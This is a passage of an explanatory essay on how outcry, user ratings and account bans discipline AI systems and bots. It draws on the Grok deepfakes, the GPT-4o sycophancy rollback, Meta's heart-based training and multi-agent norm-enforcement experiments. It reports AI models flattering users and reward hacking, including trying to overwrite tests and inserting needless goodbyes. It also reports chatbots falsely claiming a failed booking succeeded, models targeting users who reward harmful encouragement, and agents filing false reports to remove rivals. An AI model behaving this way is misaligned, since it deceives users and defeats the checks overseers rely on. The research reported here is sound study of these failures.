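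Some evidence suggests otherwise. X stopped Grok's account worldwide from putting real people in revealing clothing in images, including in the United States, where political criticism was much milder. The company also changed the separate Grok service, although Ofcom's powers over it were doubtful because British law only partly covers chatbots. The company may have wanted to please a regulator that was still investigating X, or to avoid more bad publicity.

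Outcry alone may also have done X very little harm. On 6 January its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, although he did not mention the images. In the condition p × s > b, the benefit b of leaving the feature alone was large, and complaints that brought in traffic were hardly a penalty. A fine of a tenth of worldwide revenue would be a serious penalty even if it were unlikely.

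The outcry still mattered, because regulators were responding to it. Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* called the January restrictions a rare win for regulators, and the company most likely introduced them because of regulatory pressure. Neither Ofcom nor the Commission has fined X over the images so far, so that pressure came from the prospect of a penalty.

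Meanwhile, xAI has tried to shift the penalty to users. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first such case against a user (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*).

The anger has also led to new law. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people without their consent took effect in December, and the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such tools off their services, according to Mejor Informado's *UE prohíbe deepfakes sexuales sin consentimiento y regula apps*. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones.

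### Naming companies without threatening them

An older case comes closer to showing the effect of publicity alone. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photo, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. It named the companies whose programs it tested: Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, about six months after the first results were published, and added two companies that the first study had not named. These were the error rates for darker-skinned women.

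| Company | Named in 2018? | First test | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The named companies had all released new versions with lower error rates, while the two companies that had not been named did about as badly as the named ones had at the start. None of the named companies faced a fine, so embarrassment and the fear of losing customers seem the most likely causes of the improvement. They also had a specific problem to fix, since their error rates had been published and anyone could measure them again.

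But this compares three companies with two, and nobody assigned them at random. Amazon and Kairos have no earlier figures, so they may also have been improving from an even worse start. The second test also used the same photographs as the first, which were official portraits of politicians. A company could have tuned its product to that kind of picture without improving as much on ordinary snapshots.

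Most incidents get far less attention than either of these. *Who Is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues, 2025) examined 202 privacy and ethics incidents involving AI and found few corrective measures or legal actions. The true number of fixes is probably higher, because reporters are more likely to cover a scandal than a repair made months later. Even so, the famous cases are a poor guide to how reliably outcry brings change, since they are famous because so many people complained.

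### Outcry that asks for something else

People also protest when a company takes away something they like. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected at once. Within about a day the chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and it returned within days.

Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o, and others saw it as a companion. Lai argues that taking away users' choice of model helped turn these separate grievances into a collective protest. If the protesters thought anyone had broken a norm, it was OpenAI, by removing the model without warning. Hardly any of the protest was about GPT-5 breaking a norm in its answers.

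GPT-4o's flattery had also led to the rollback that April, so the users who wanted the model back were defending behavior that others thought harmful. A company that follows the loudest complaints could make its models behave worse. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

OpenAI gave way in about a day, while X took two weeks to block the images. One reason is that OpenAI still had the old model and only had to offer it again. Another may be that GPT-4o's defenders included paying customers who could cancel. Most of the people harmed by the Grok images weren't the ones using the feature, since 95% of the posts mentioning Grok's account in AI Forensics' data were replies to someone else's post.

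### Criticism as training data

Outcry can also affect models without any company deciding to respond to it. Developers train language models on text from the web, so news stories and angry posts about one model may end up in the training data of the next. This might teach the next model norms, as gossip does among people. It might also undermine those norms, because a model trained on many accounts of AI systems behaving badly may learn that this is how AI systems behave.

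Experiments suggest that training a model on discussion of AI misbehaviour can change what it does. Nathan Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on invented documents about reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The documents discussed whether Anthropic's model Claude tends to reward hack but gave no examples of how to do it. Models trained on documents saying that Claude does became more likely to reward hack themselves, and a few times tried to overwrite the tests meant to check their code. Standard further training removed the worst behaviour, though subtler effects could remain.

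In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Adding documents about AI systems acting against people's wishes to the training data made the models choose such actions more often in test scenarios. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

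Both experiments used synthetic documents in much larger quantities than a single scandal would supply, so the Grok coverage probably has only a small effect on any later model. The effect would also be slow, since months usually pass between collecting the data and releasing a model. It would be badly targeted too, because every developer who uses the same web pages gets the same stories. But Tice and colleagues' results suggest that what people write afterwards matters. An article that explains how an assistant should have handled a request may be more useful as training data than one that only repeats what went wrong.

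A model that can search the web may pick up such stories much sooner. In July 2025 xAI explained that its new model, Grok 4, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, found jokes about the previous week's scandal and answered "MechaHitler". xAI edited the system prompt to address this.

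## What do users' ratings teach later versions of a model?

Users' ratings teach a model to give replies that users like, which are often accurate and polite but sometimes flattering. A thumbs-down is the closest equivalent to frowning at a chatbot. It takes a second, carries no risk of retaliation, and concerns one particular reply. A thumbs-up is also a sanction, in the sense of a reward. But a rating does not change the model that received it. The developer has to pool it with many other ratings and train a new version, which may come out months later.

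### From a thumbs-down to a new version

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about their business plan, gets a sneering answer and clicks thumbs-down. The company stores the rating with the conversation. When it later chooses which ratings to train on, it may throw out those that look like spam or would teach the wrong lesson, such as a thumbs-down for refusing to help with a fraud.

The ratings cover only replies that the model has already given, while training needs scores for a great many new ones. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate a reply. If people have compared pairs of replies to the same request, developers often use the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B as

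P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two replies. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible.

A thumbs-down rates a single reply rather than comparing two, so learning from it requires another method, such as training the reward model to estimate how likely a reply is to get a thumbs-up. Some products also collect comparisons. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how ChatGPT asked users who had regenerated a reply whether the new one was better, worse or the same.

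The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to favour high-scoring replies. Developers usually combine several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published guidelines, and whether users like them. A simple way to combine these signals is a weighted sum, in which the developer decides how much each one counts.

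Finally, the company tests the new version and decides whether to release it. OpenAI uses automated evaluations, safety checks, hands-on testing by experts, and an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the company looks at their ratings and behaviour. User ratings therefore affect both training and the release decision. If training has made a model too agreeable, the A/B test will probably not reveal the problem, because users in the test will like the model's answers.

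The whole cycle, from collecting ratings to releasing an update, is slow. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about its first year, roughly one every ten weeks. Training can be quick, though. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that a round of reinforcement learning at Meta took one to two days on 256 specialised chips. Most of the delay probably comes from collecting ratings, testing and deciding when to release.

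### How one complaint gets lost

A single complaint has almost no effect on the reward model. Suppose 1,000 people compare two replies and 600 of them prefer A. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these choices best when A's score is 0.405 higher than B's. If one more person prefers B, the gap shrinks to 0.403.

The other 400 votes for B may have little effect either. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring reply, A, more likely, rather than training the model to produce each reply as often as people preferred it. If those 400 people voted against A because it insulted them, the model may still learn to insult them. Between people, by contrast, one person taking offence can be enough to make the speaker stop.

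A click also carries very little information. The person with the business plan may have disliked the sneering, the length of the answer, or the news that the plan was bad. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on data that recorded only whether each reply had received a heart emoji, so a reply that infuriated someone counted the same as one that the user read and left alone.

### When flattery wins

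The weight on user ratings can decide whether training favours honesty or flattery. In an invented example, a candid reply to the business plan scores well on the developer's main reward signal but badly with users, and a flattering reply does the opposite. The total score is

(1 − w) × main reward + w × user rating

where w is the weight on user ratings (a setting the developer chooses, not one of the model's own weights).

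| Reply | Main reward | User rating | Total if w = 0.3 | Total if w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The candid reply's total is 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering reply's is 0.5 + 0.4w, so the flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds 0.375. A small change in the weight w can therefore reverse which reply the model learns to give.

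The threshold also depends on how reliably the main reward gives flattery a low score. If it gave the flattering reply 0.7 instead of 0.5, that reply would score higher overall at any w above about 0.17. Keeping the weight on user ratings low does little to prevent flattery if the main reward also scores it too highly.

### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. This behaviour broke a written norm as well as a social one, because OpenAI's guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

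OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out within days and said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an ordinary part of training. Only the second, published on 2 May, disclosed that this update had added a new reward signal based on those ratings.

According to the second account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The same thing happens in the invented example when w rises past the threshold. But OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not give the weights, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

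The tests before release mostly looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none of them named sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the new version, which it later called the wrong decision.

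OpenAI spent the two days after the release watching how people used the model and what they said about it. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first fix came about three days after the release began, and the full fix came after about five.

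Ratings helped cause this breach, and wider complaints seem to have helped expose it. OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up in its first account, though it did not say in either account which evidence had convinced it. Someone rating a single reply sees only that it was kind about their own idea, while people who complain in public can compare many replies, notice that the model praises everything, and say so.

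OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testers' opinions, offer an optional trial phase for some updates, and list known limitations with each update. It said it would change how it collected and used ratings and give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on ratings.

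### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues tested this kind of training on real users. People who used Meta's chatbot could press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which they did for about one message in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts because users who gave more of them on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week. They trained a reward model on a million conversations, a tenth of which had hearts. They then used it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety to train three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

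| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The training led users to give more hearts, but the absolute gain was small, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128 in the aggressive version. The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Han and colleagues say they achieved the 28% increase while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but this is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts.

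A model can learn the wrong lesson from users' approval. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The aggressive version began saying goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes in every reply, which Han and colleagues call reward hacking. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

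The heart-based reward model also sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. A rating system can therefore penalise a model for following a norm, much as some players in public goods games punish those who cooperate. Filtering out these refusals barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to offset the low scores.

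### Simulated users who reward harm

An older experiment produced much worse behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, the chatbot would say that the booking had succeeded, or try to talk the user out of the trip.

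In another scenario, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Williams and colleagues made only some of these users "gameable", meaning those users would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An A/B test that compared only averages would hardly show this, since 98% of users would see nothing wrong.

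Standard remedies did not work reliably. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but it led to a subtler fault in the booking scenario, where the chatbot stopped falsely claiming success and instead steered people away from booking.

These results show what training can do with bad ratings, but they don't measure how often real people give them. The researchers set up the simulated users to reward harm, and acknowledge that one of their scenarios was unrealistic. The models they used are also now far out of date. Han and colleagues worked with real users and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and the worst behaviour they described was an irritating tendency to say goodbye. But they looked mainly at overall rates and samples of replies, so they could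 have missed harm to a small group.

### Do people give flattery better ratings?

People seem to rate flattering replies more highly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other. Participants rated the flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to use it again.

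The flattery made participants behave worse towards other people. Those who discussed a real conflict with the flattering chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends than those who talked to the critical one. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had seen flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had seen critical ones.

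The experiments randomly assigned people to the two kinds of reply, so they are good evidence that agreement itself raises ratings. However, they included no neutral reply for comparison. Cheng and colleagues found that people tended to read neutral replies as taking their side. Participants may have disliked disapproval more than they enjoyed flattery. If so, a tactful but honest reply might narrow the gap in ratings.

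Ratings from real users show the same pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude that might leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. In some, Claude confirmed users' theories that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote entire messages to romantic partners, which users appeared to send unchanged. Severe cases of even the most common kind made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe problems received more thumbs-up than average.

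This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the conversations also differed in other ways. Han and colleagues found that people give hearts most readily in emotional conversations, so the subject matter may explain part of the higher approval. Sharma and colleagues also note that people who leave ratings are not typical of all users.

Some harm appears only after the user has rated the response. A few users came back to tell Claude that they regretted sending messages it had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed and still held them afterwards, so even a later rating might not have revealed the problem. ChatGPT did not let users revise a rating when Cooper and Zafiroglu studied it in 2023. In ordinary life, a complaint about bad advice still counts if it comes weeks later.

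### Who rates and who cannot

Very few conversations get a rating, and users choose whether to give one. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, recruited mainly through online forums and a paid survey site. Daily users were more likely to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to write comments. Three-quarters of the sample were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. The sample does not represent ChatGPT's users in general, and the public and the product have changed a great deal since then. But voluntary ratings are likely to come more from enthusiasts than from people who tried the product once and left.

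Raters also seem to think more about performance than about norms. The 152 people who had written comments were asked why they wrote their latest one, and concern about social or ethical problems was the least common of the listed motives. Most wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on their particular use of the product, or report a fault. Only 11% had heard anything back from OpenAI. Of the 78 people who had never used the rating features, about a third did not know they existed.

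The people a reply harms often cannot rate it. A tenant may be delighted with a rude letter to the landlord, but the landlord cannot rate the letter. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the person left out was the friend or relative who did not get an apology, and the flattering replies were less likely to mention that person's point of view. Ratings of the Grok images would have been even more perverse, since the users who asked for them had every reason to approve of a picture and complain about a refusal.

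When sanctions are face-to-face, a victim or a bystander can object, but in training, third parties depend on whoever writes the developer's guidelines and judges replies by them. Those judgements enter training through the main reward and the safety reward. Giving user ratings more weight therefore reduces the influence of the only signals likely to reflect the interests of people outside the conversation.

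### Tay and organised misuse

Users can also mislead a system on purpose, as they did with Microsoft's Tay in 2016. The company had designed the chatbot to talk like a young American and to learn from the people it talked to on Twitter. Groups of users fed it racist and misogynistic material, and it soon praised Hitler in its posts. Peter Lee, a vice-president at the company, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness in the system.

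Tay had no ratings. Users discovered that it would repeat a sentence if they told it to, and some of its worst posts were repetitions of this kind rather than things it had learned.

Modern rating systems are slower, which gives the developer time to inspect the data before training. They may still be fairly easy to manipulate because few people rate messages. If ordinary users give a heart to one message in a thousand, someone who gives a heart to every message has as much influence as a thousand ordinary users who each send as many messages. A few hundred organised people could strongly influence the ratings on a subject that seldom comes up. Han and colleagues did little filtering and left hostile examples in their data, relying on the safety reward to limit the damage. Williams and colleagues warn that users might train a model to misbehave only with people who fit a certain profile,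 which testers could easily miss.

### Making ratings more useful

Users' ratings cost almost nothing, arrive constantly and cover uses that the company's testers would not think of. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, point out that audits and risk assessments are too expensive to run continuously. They also suggest that users may be more representative than paid annotators, though this depends on which users respond.

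Ratings can also teach a model to follow norms. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false answers, together with other data, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to state falsehoods. Ratings work best for this kind of fault, because users can often discover the mistake and want the next version to avoid it. Users are much less reliable judges of flattery, because they enjoy receiving it.

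Better-designed feedback tools could make each rating more informative. Frik and colleagues worked with eBay to review the feedback tools in 32 products with generative AI, and found that many were hard to find, used unclear terms and offered users little in return for their feedback. They cite an experiment in which models learned more from comments on particular parts of their output than from an overall verdict. A box marked "rude" or "too flattering" would at least separate these complaints from complaints that an answer is wrong. But more boxes take more effort to fill in, and most people already ignore a single button.

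As another remedy, Han and colleagues propose that training count hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores together. In the invented example, suppose a reply must score at least 0.7 on the main reward before its user rating counts. The flattering reply scores 0.5, so its popularity would not help it, and the candid reply would win however much weight user ratings carried. This is a sensible change, but it still depends on the main reward giving flattery a low score.

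Developers could also ask for ratings later, once users know whether the advice worked. Later ratings would help account for users' regrets and fit OpenAI's promise to pay more attention to long-term satisfaction. But long-term measures are harder to use in training. Han and colleagues found that it is difficult to predict from particular replies whether a user will come back. A flattering model may also do well if measured by return visits, since Cheng's participants were more willing to return to one.

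None of these changes would give a say to people who do not use the product. Cooper and Zafiroglu propose discussions in which users, developers and other members of the public hear each other's reasons and can change their minds. They also say the public should be able to discuss what companies use these models for, as well as what the models say. Such discussions would be much slower than clicking a button and could not cover every reply, but landlords could join a discussion that produces a rule about letters to landlords.

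## What does banning a bot account achieve?

Banning a bot account stops it from posting under that name. The agent that was using the account will behave as before on another site or under a new name unless its operator changes it or switches it off. Platforms still ban accounts in huge numbers, partly because they can do it without the difficult step of tracing a breach to the operator. But an unidentified operator may lose nothing except the account.

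### From detection to a new account

The platform first has to notice that software is running the account. It can look at how fast the account posts, whether many accounts behave alike, and whether the account uses the official interface for programs (the API) or imitates a person clicking around the website. Users also report accounts that seem automated. Agents built with OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on one's own computer, are harder to spot because they connect from ordinary home internet addresses, as Mint's *Days after AI Spam warning, X rolls out automation detection measures* explains.

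A platform that suspects an account of being automated can label it as such and let it keep operating, or challenge it to prove that a person is there. If the account fails the challenge, the platform restricts or suspends it. The platform can also do this without issuing a challenge first. The operator may appeal. An operator who loses the appeal, or doesn't file one, can open another account.

Whether it is worth coming back depends on what an account costs and how long it lasts. If an account costs c to set up, earns v a day and survives for L days, then the operator gains from opening another one as long as

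v × L > c

Suppose an account costs $2 and earns 50 cents a day. The platform then has to ban it within four days, or the operator makes a profit and has a reason to open another. The platform can shorten L by detecting bots sooner, or raise c by making accounts harder to open. A Reddit moderator quoted by PPC Land (2026) wanted the second, and proposed that an account be at least a year old before it could hide its posting history. This arithmetic doesn't apply to someone who runs an agent out of curiosity and doesn't expect to earn money.

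### Reddit's labels and challenges

In a post on 25 March 2026 headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced labels for permitted bots, checks on suspicious accounts and easier ways to report them. The labels began to appear on account profiles on 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Developers can register their bots to get a label, and Reddit also notifies accounts it has identified as automated.

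For many bots, a label is hardly a sanction. A useful bot can keep working, and people know they are talking to a bot. But for a bot that only works if it passes as a person, a label would be nearly as bad as a ban, so its operator is unlikely to register it and Reddit has to find it by other means.

Reddit may ask an account that behaves like a bot to show that there is a human behind it, and may restrict the account if it fails. Biometric Update reports that the company told users such checks would be rare and would not amount to "sitewide human verification". The lightest check is a passkey, which lets someone log in by unlocking a device, for example with a fingerprint. A passkey shows that a person did something, but the same person could do it for fifty accounts. Reddit is also considering outside services that use biometrics to check that each account belongs to a different individual.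 Government ID is its least preferred option, which it would use only where the law requires.

Even a perfect check would show only that a person is behind the account. Huffman chose not to restrict AI-written text across the site, though individual communities can. So someone who passes the check and then pastes in a chatbot's replies all day has complied with the site-wide rule. That person can at least be embarrassed, which restores some of the force of a face-to-face sanction.

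Reddit says that it removes about 100,000 accounts a day, often before any user has seen them. According to a corrected PPC Land article, Reddit had been removing accounts at this rate for a long time, and the figure is not part of its new measures. If bans persuaded most operators to give up, we would expect the number to fall. It could stay high for other reasons, such as better detection or more people trying to run bots, but it is not evidence that operators are changing their behaviour.

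### X's campaign against reply bots

X allows automation, but its *Automation rules* (2026), updated in April, require anyone who wants to run an AI reply bot to get explicit written approval first. Under X's *Developer Agreement*, even an approved bot may not impersonate a human. X evidently does not object to AI replies in themselves, since the best-known AI reply bot on the site is its own Grok account.

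X's rules make users responsible for whatever an application does with their account. If a user breaks the rules, X may hide the account's posts from search results, suspend the account, or suspend other accounts associated with it. Suspending associated accounts is potentially the most effective of these sanctions, because operators can replace a bot's account in minutes but many would be sorry to lose a personal account with years of posts and followers.

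Enforcement became much more aggressive in February 2026. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, warned that "if a human is not tapping on the screen", X would probably suspend the account and everything associated with it, even if the owner was just experimenting. He advised people to hold off on connecting their agents, or to use the official API. Later that month, X tightened the API's limits on automated replies, but exempted enterprise customers and public utility apps (PiunikaWeb, 2026). The change did not affect other automated posts.

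In March, people began to complain that X had wrongly suspended them for "inauthentic behaviors". PiunikaWeb collected their complaints. Some of the users had barely posted. X rejected some appeals within seconds, and it emailed other users to say it had restored accounts that they still could not use. Bier said that a bug in a new spam filter had wrongly flagged some accounts for about 12 hours, and that X had reinstated 99% of them.

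Bier's explanation probably covers only part of the problem. One person who complained said that X had suspended an account with 249,000 followers for more than four months, far longer than a 12-hour bug in March could explain. The 99% also includes only accounts that X itself attributed to the bug, so it leaves out people whom X wrongly suspended for other reasons or still believes to be bots.

In July, X removed 42,000 accounts that were using chatbots to reply to people, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). The company posted updates on the campaign for 24 hours. Montti reports in *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (2026) that one spammer changed methods 40 times. This spammer responded quickly to the sanction, but by getting better at evading it. People learn from penalties how to avoid them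 as well as how to follow norms, and a spammer testing a filter gets prompt feedback.

A month later X said it had found another 200,000 bot accounts, run from China, about 200 of which were posting against AI data centres (TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*). That was almost five times the number it found in July, though these may have been a different kind of bot from the ones it was looking for then.

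All of these numbers come from the companies, and nobody outside them has confirmed Reddit's 100,000 daily removals or X's figures of 42,000 accounts, 200,000 accounts and 99% reinstated. Outside firms measure invalid advertising traffic on Reddit, but that doesn't show whether the accounts Reddit removed were bots. Neither company has said how many of the accounts it removed belonged to people, or how many operators came back.

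### LinkedIn and the AI cofounder

LinkedIn asks members to use their real names and forbids bots in its terms. The journalist Evan Ratliff set up a start-up staffed by AI agents and made a LinkedIn profile for one of them, which he presented as his cofounder. LinkedIn banned the account. Because the norm was that members should be people, the agent could not have complied by writing better posts. Ratliff could still use the agent for everything else. The ban protected other members from talking to a machine without knowing it, which was presumably all LinkedIn wanted.

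### Why an accurate detector still bans people

A platform can wrongly ban many people even if its bot detector is right nearly all the time, because people far outnumber bots. Suppose a hypothetical platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 50,000 (5%) are bots. Its detector catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 1% of the people. If the platform suspends every flagged account, it suspends 45,000 bots and 9,500 people, so about 17% of the 54,500 suspended accounts belong to people.

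In general, if b is the share of accounts that are bots, d the share of bots that the detector catches and f the share of people it wrongly flags, the proportion of suspensions that fall on people is

(1 − b) × f / ((1 − b) × f + b × d)

The share of mistaken suspensions rises as bots become rarer. If only 1% of accounts were bots, the same detector would flag 9,000 bots and 9,900 people, so just over half of the suspensions would be mistakes.

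Challenging accounts before suspending them helps a great deal. Suppose 95% of the flagged people pass the challenge, and 10% of the flagged bots also pass, perhaps because their operators complete it for them.

| | Suspend at once | Challenge first |
|---|---|---|
| Bots suspended | 45,000 | 40,500 |
| People suspended | 9,500 | 475 |
| Share of suspensions that hit people | 17% | 1% |
| Bots still active | 5,000 | 9,500 |

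The platform leaves another 4,500 bots running and spares about 9,000 people from a ban. Most users would probably accept that trade-off, though the 9,025 people who passed still had to prove that they were human, and some of those asked for biometric data might leave rather than provide it. A good appeals process can also restore accounts to people banned by mistake, but they go without their accounts until the appeal succeeds. An appeals process that refuses people within seconds, as X's users described, helps very little.

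Now suppose that the platform suspends everyone at once and that the operators of 80% of the suspended bots open new accounts. Then 36,000 bots return and join the 5,000 that the detector missed. The platform can truthfully announce 54,500 removals, although the number of bots has fallen by only 9,000, from 50,000 to 41,000. If it catches the returning bots next month, it can count those removals too. Counts like Reddit's and X's are a poor measure of what bans achieve. The number of bots still active, or how long the average bot lasts before it is banned, would be a much better measure.

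### False reports as a weapon

Reddit wants to take more notice of users' reports, including comments that say an account might be a bot. Some Reddit users worried that people with unpopular views would be reported maliciously to force them through a check. PPC Land notes that Huffman's post gave no specific safeguards against this. The danger is greater if bots file the reports.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested what happens when AI agents police one another in three simulated environments. In the first, agents marketed products on social media and competed for votes from simulated users. In the second, competing chatbots answered the same requests and users picked the better answer. In the third, agents ran fishing businesses on a shared lake, where overfishing could wipe out the stock. Each environment had written norms, such as a ban on deceptive claims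 about products, and any agent could report another for breaking them. Under the simplest rule, a single report removed the accused agent for the rest of the game.

Half of the agents in each run were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of them by training a model on examples of bad advice and insecure computer code, which had nothing to do with the games. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely. The good agents came from the same model, trained on good advice and secure code. In other runs, the researchers simply told the bad agents to win at all costs, or even to abuse the reporting system.

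The badly trained agents broke the norms more often, and in the marketing and chatbot games they also filed many false reports. Nobody had trained or told them to file these, but some wrote in their reasoning that a report would get rid of a competitor. Because of the false reports, the simple rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in both games.

The fishing game went better. An agent that takes too many fish hurts everyone else, so even a selfish agent benefits from reporting the real culprits. The badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate. In the marketing game, an agent benefits from getting any rival removed, whether or not that rival follows the rules. Agents told to win at all costs ruined the fishing game too. They reported one another so indiscriminately that most were removed within three rounds.

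False reporting resembles the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues found among people, but reports in these games were free and could permanently remove a competitor.

### Keeping track of who reports honestly

Ye and Steinhardt then tried having a small language model check each report before any agent was removed. This helped in every setting they tested, but an agent whose report failed the check could file another. To prevent this, they tried removing agents that filed false reports. That worked very well against agents they had told to abuse the system, but it also punished good agents for honest mistakes. In the chatbot game with badly trained agents, it did worse than removing agents at random.

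The most dependable rule kept a reliability score for every reporter:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that passed the check, f is the number that failed, and k sets how heavily failures count. A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. The platform checks an accused agent only when the scores of the agents reporting it add up to at least 2/3, so one report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but one from an agent known for false reports is not. The first false report adds k to the bottom of the fraction, the second adds 2k and the third adds 3k.

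The rising penalty is meant to stop agents from hiding false reports among true ones. If every false report counted the same as a true one, an agent with ten of each would still have a score of 0.52. With the rising penalty and k = 3, its score would be 0.07, and the platform would practically ignore it. One honest mistake lowers a newcomer's score to 0.33, which the agent can raise again with accurate reports.

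These were the results with the badly trained agents. A score of 1 means a rule did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores mean it removed more bad agents for every good one lost.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
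| Track reliability, equal weights | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Track reliability, rising penalty | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The rule with the rising penalty ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of game and type of bad agent. No rule was best in all 12, so a platform that knew what kind of abuse to expect could sometimes do better with a different one.

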